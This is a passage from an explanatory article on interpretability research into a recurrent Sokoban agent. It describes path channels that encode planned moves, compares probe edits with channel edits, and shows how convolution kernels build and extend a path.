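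The comparison of next moves favours single channels about as much as a test could, because the concept is the network's own output, measured in the last layer just before the final block. For planned box moves, a harder case, the best probe reached 86.4%. A sparse version with 63 non-zero weights, about 13 for each of the five answers, reached only 73.1%, which suggests that the network spreads this information over many channels.

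### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 study of the same network by four of the same researchers, looks at how this spread-out plan is organised. The researchers inspected all 96 hidden-state channels by eye and labelled 75 of them:

| What the channel follows | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 |
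| A mixture of planned directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are called path channels. Several channels represent the same direction of movement, including six for boxes moving down. Some of these cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover the more distant future. This lets the network plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down from the same square later.

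So a single channel can have a clear meaning even though the network needs several to represent the whole plan.

Labelling channels by eye is error-prone, so to check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the current board alone. The labels are less convincing for the mixed channels, which had an average correlation of 0.48, not far above the 0.40 for channels with no label.

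They also wiped each path channel's memory between steps, so that it held only what it could recompute from the current board and the other channels. This lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Editing channels instead of probe directions

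*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also reports how often editing groups of channels could make the agent take a different action. As in the earlier best-case figures, any alternative action counted as a success.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

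The researchers conclude that probes give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which makes the probes good for prediction but worse for control. The evidence is strong for agent moves. For box moves, the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 and 82.5 ± 2.5), so there may be no real difference. The near-perfect result for next-move channels is unsurprising, since the final block reads the move from them.

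Part of the probes' disadvantage may also come from using a single square rather than from combining channels. Many channels in this network are shifted relative to the board, so the activation for a square appears one or two squares away, and the shift varies by channel. The researchers corrected for these shifts when they studied the channels. A probe that takes all its inputs from one square can't line them up, and an edit at that square changes the wrong position in a shifted channel.

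The table also doesn't show that changing one channel is enough to change a plan. To redirect a box, the researchers edited a group of labelled channels. This group is a combination too, although they chose it by inspection instead of by fitting weights.

### How the kernels build a path

Because the channels can be interpreted, the weights between them can be too. The researchers found that the network begins a path next to boxes and targets, and that 3 × 3 kernels then extend it. Suppose a box stands on the first of four squares in a row, and a simplified "right" channel has activations of (1, 0, 0, 0) there. A kernel that keeps each value and also copies it one square to the right would change these to (1, 1, 0, 0) and then (1, 1, 1, 0), with activations capped at 1. Other kernels copy values in the opposite direction, starting from the target. This explains why Bush and colleagues, using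 probes on their own agent, had seen paths grow from both ends.

Kernels that change a path's direction have smaller weights, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path until the path fades and another route can replace it. When two directions are active at one square, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one remains.

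The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the network's activations. They picked moments when a planned move had just faded beside a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and in 48.9% for short-term ones, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

They also used the account to predict an odd mistake. If the agent takes whichever path connects first, it should prefer a long path that is nearly complete to a short one that isn't. They started the network with two partly drawn paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer path, because the kernels completed it with a stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

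Large levels gave a more practical test. The network normally fails on zigzag levels bigger than 15 × 15, because activations fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that update the cell state by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25. (Since the original final block accepts only 10 × 10 boards, a small probe for the next move took its place.)

Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, developed similar kernels and similar numbers of path channels. The account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving a wall slightly can change its plan for no apparent reason.

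### Why these channels might be cleaner than an image classifier's

The most obvious explanation is that Sokoban has few concepts. The network has to keep track of walls, boxes, targets, its own position and moves in four directions, and it has 96 channels. It can use several channels for each direction, so it has little need for superposition. AlexNet, by contrast, has far fewer filters in its last convolutional layer than Broden has concepts. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of the three studies tests it. One test would be to train narrower networks and see whether their channels are harder to interpret.

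Bush and colleagues' comparison of small and large patches supports the claim that the plan for a square is stored at or near that square, but this doesn't explain why the plan lies along the channel axes. If the network's grid lines up with the board, a plan can grow by one square with each convolution. But a convolution can mix channels, so it could extend a plan stored in a combination of channels just as well.

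The gates are a better candidate for explaining why single channels line up with directions, because they act on each channel separately, as a ReLU does. If two directions shared a pair of channels, the network couldn't easily switch one off and keep the other. In the path-channel study, replacing the i, j or o gate with its average left the network unable to solve any level, while doing the same to the f gate reduced its solve rate by only 2.7%. The trained network therefore depends on most of its gates, but this doesn't show that they caused the alignment. Rotating the channels at random, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, would at least measure how much better the original channels line up with directions than random combinations do.

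A network without gates or memory would help distinguish between these explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained such a network, a ResNet, on the same levels. A linear probe on all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, almost as well as in the recurrent network, so a readable plan needs neither gates nor memory. They didn't report whether single channels in the ResNet are as clean as those in the recurrent network.

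Some of the difference may also come from the choice of concepts. Labels such as "dog" come from people, and a classifier may use different categories. The labels for planned moves come from the agent's own later behaviour, so they describe something the network has to work out to act.
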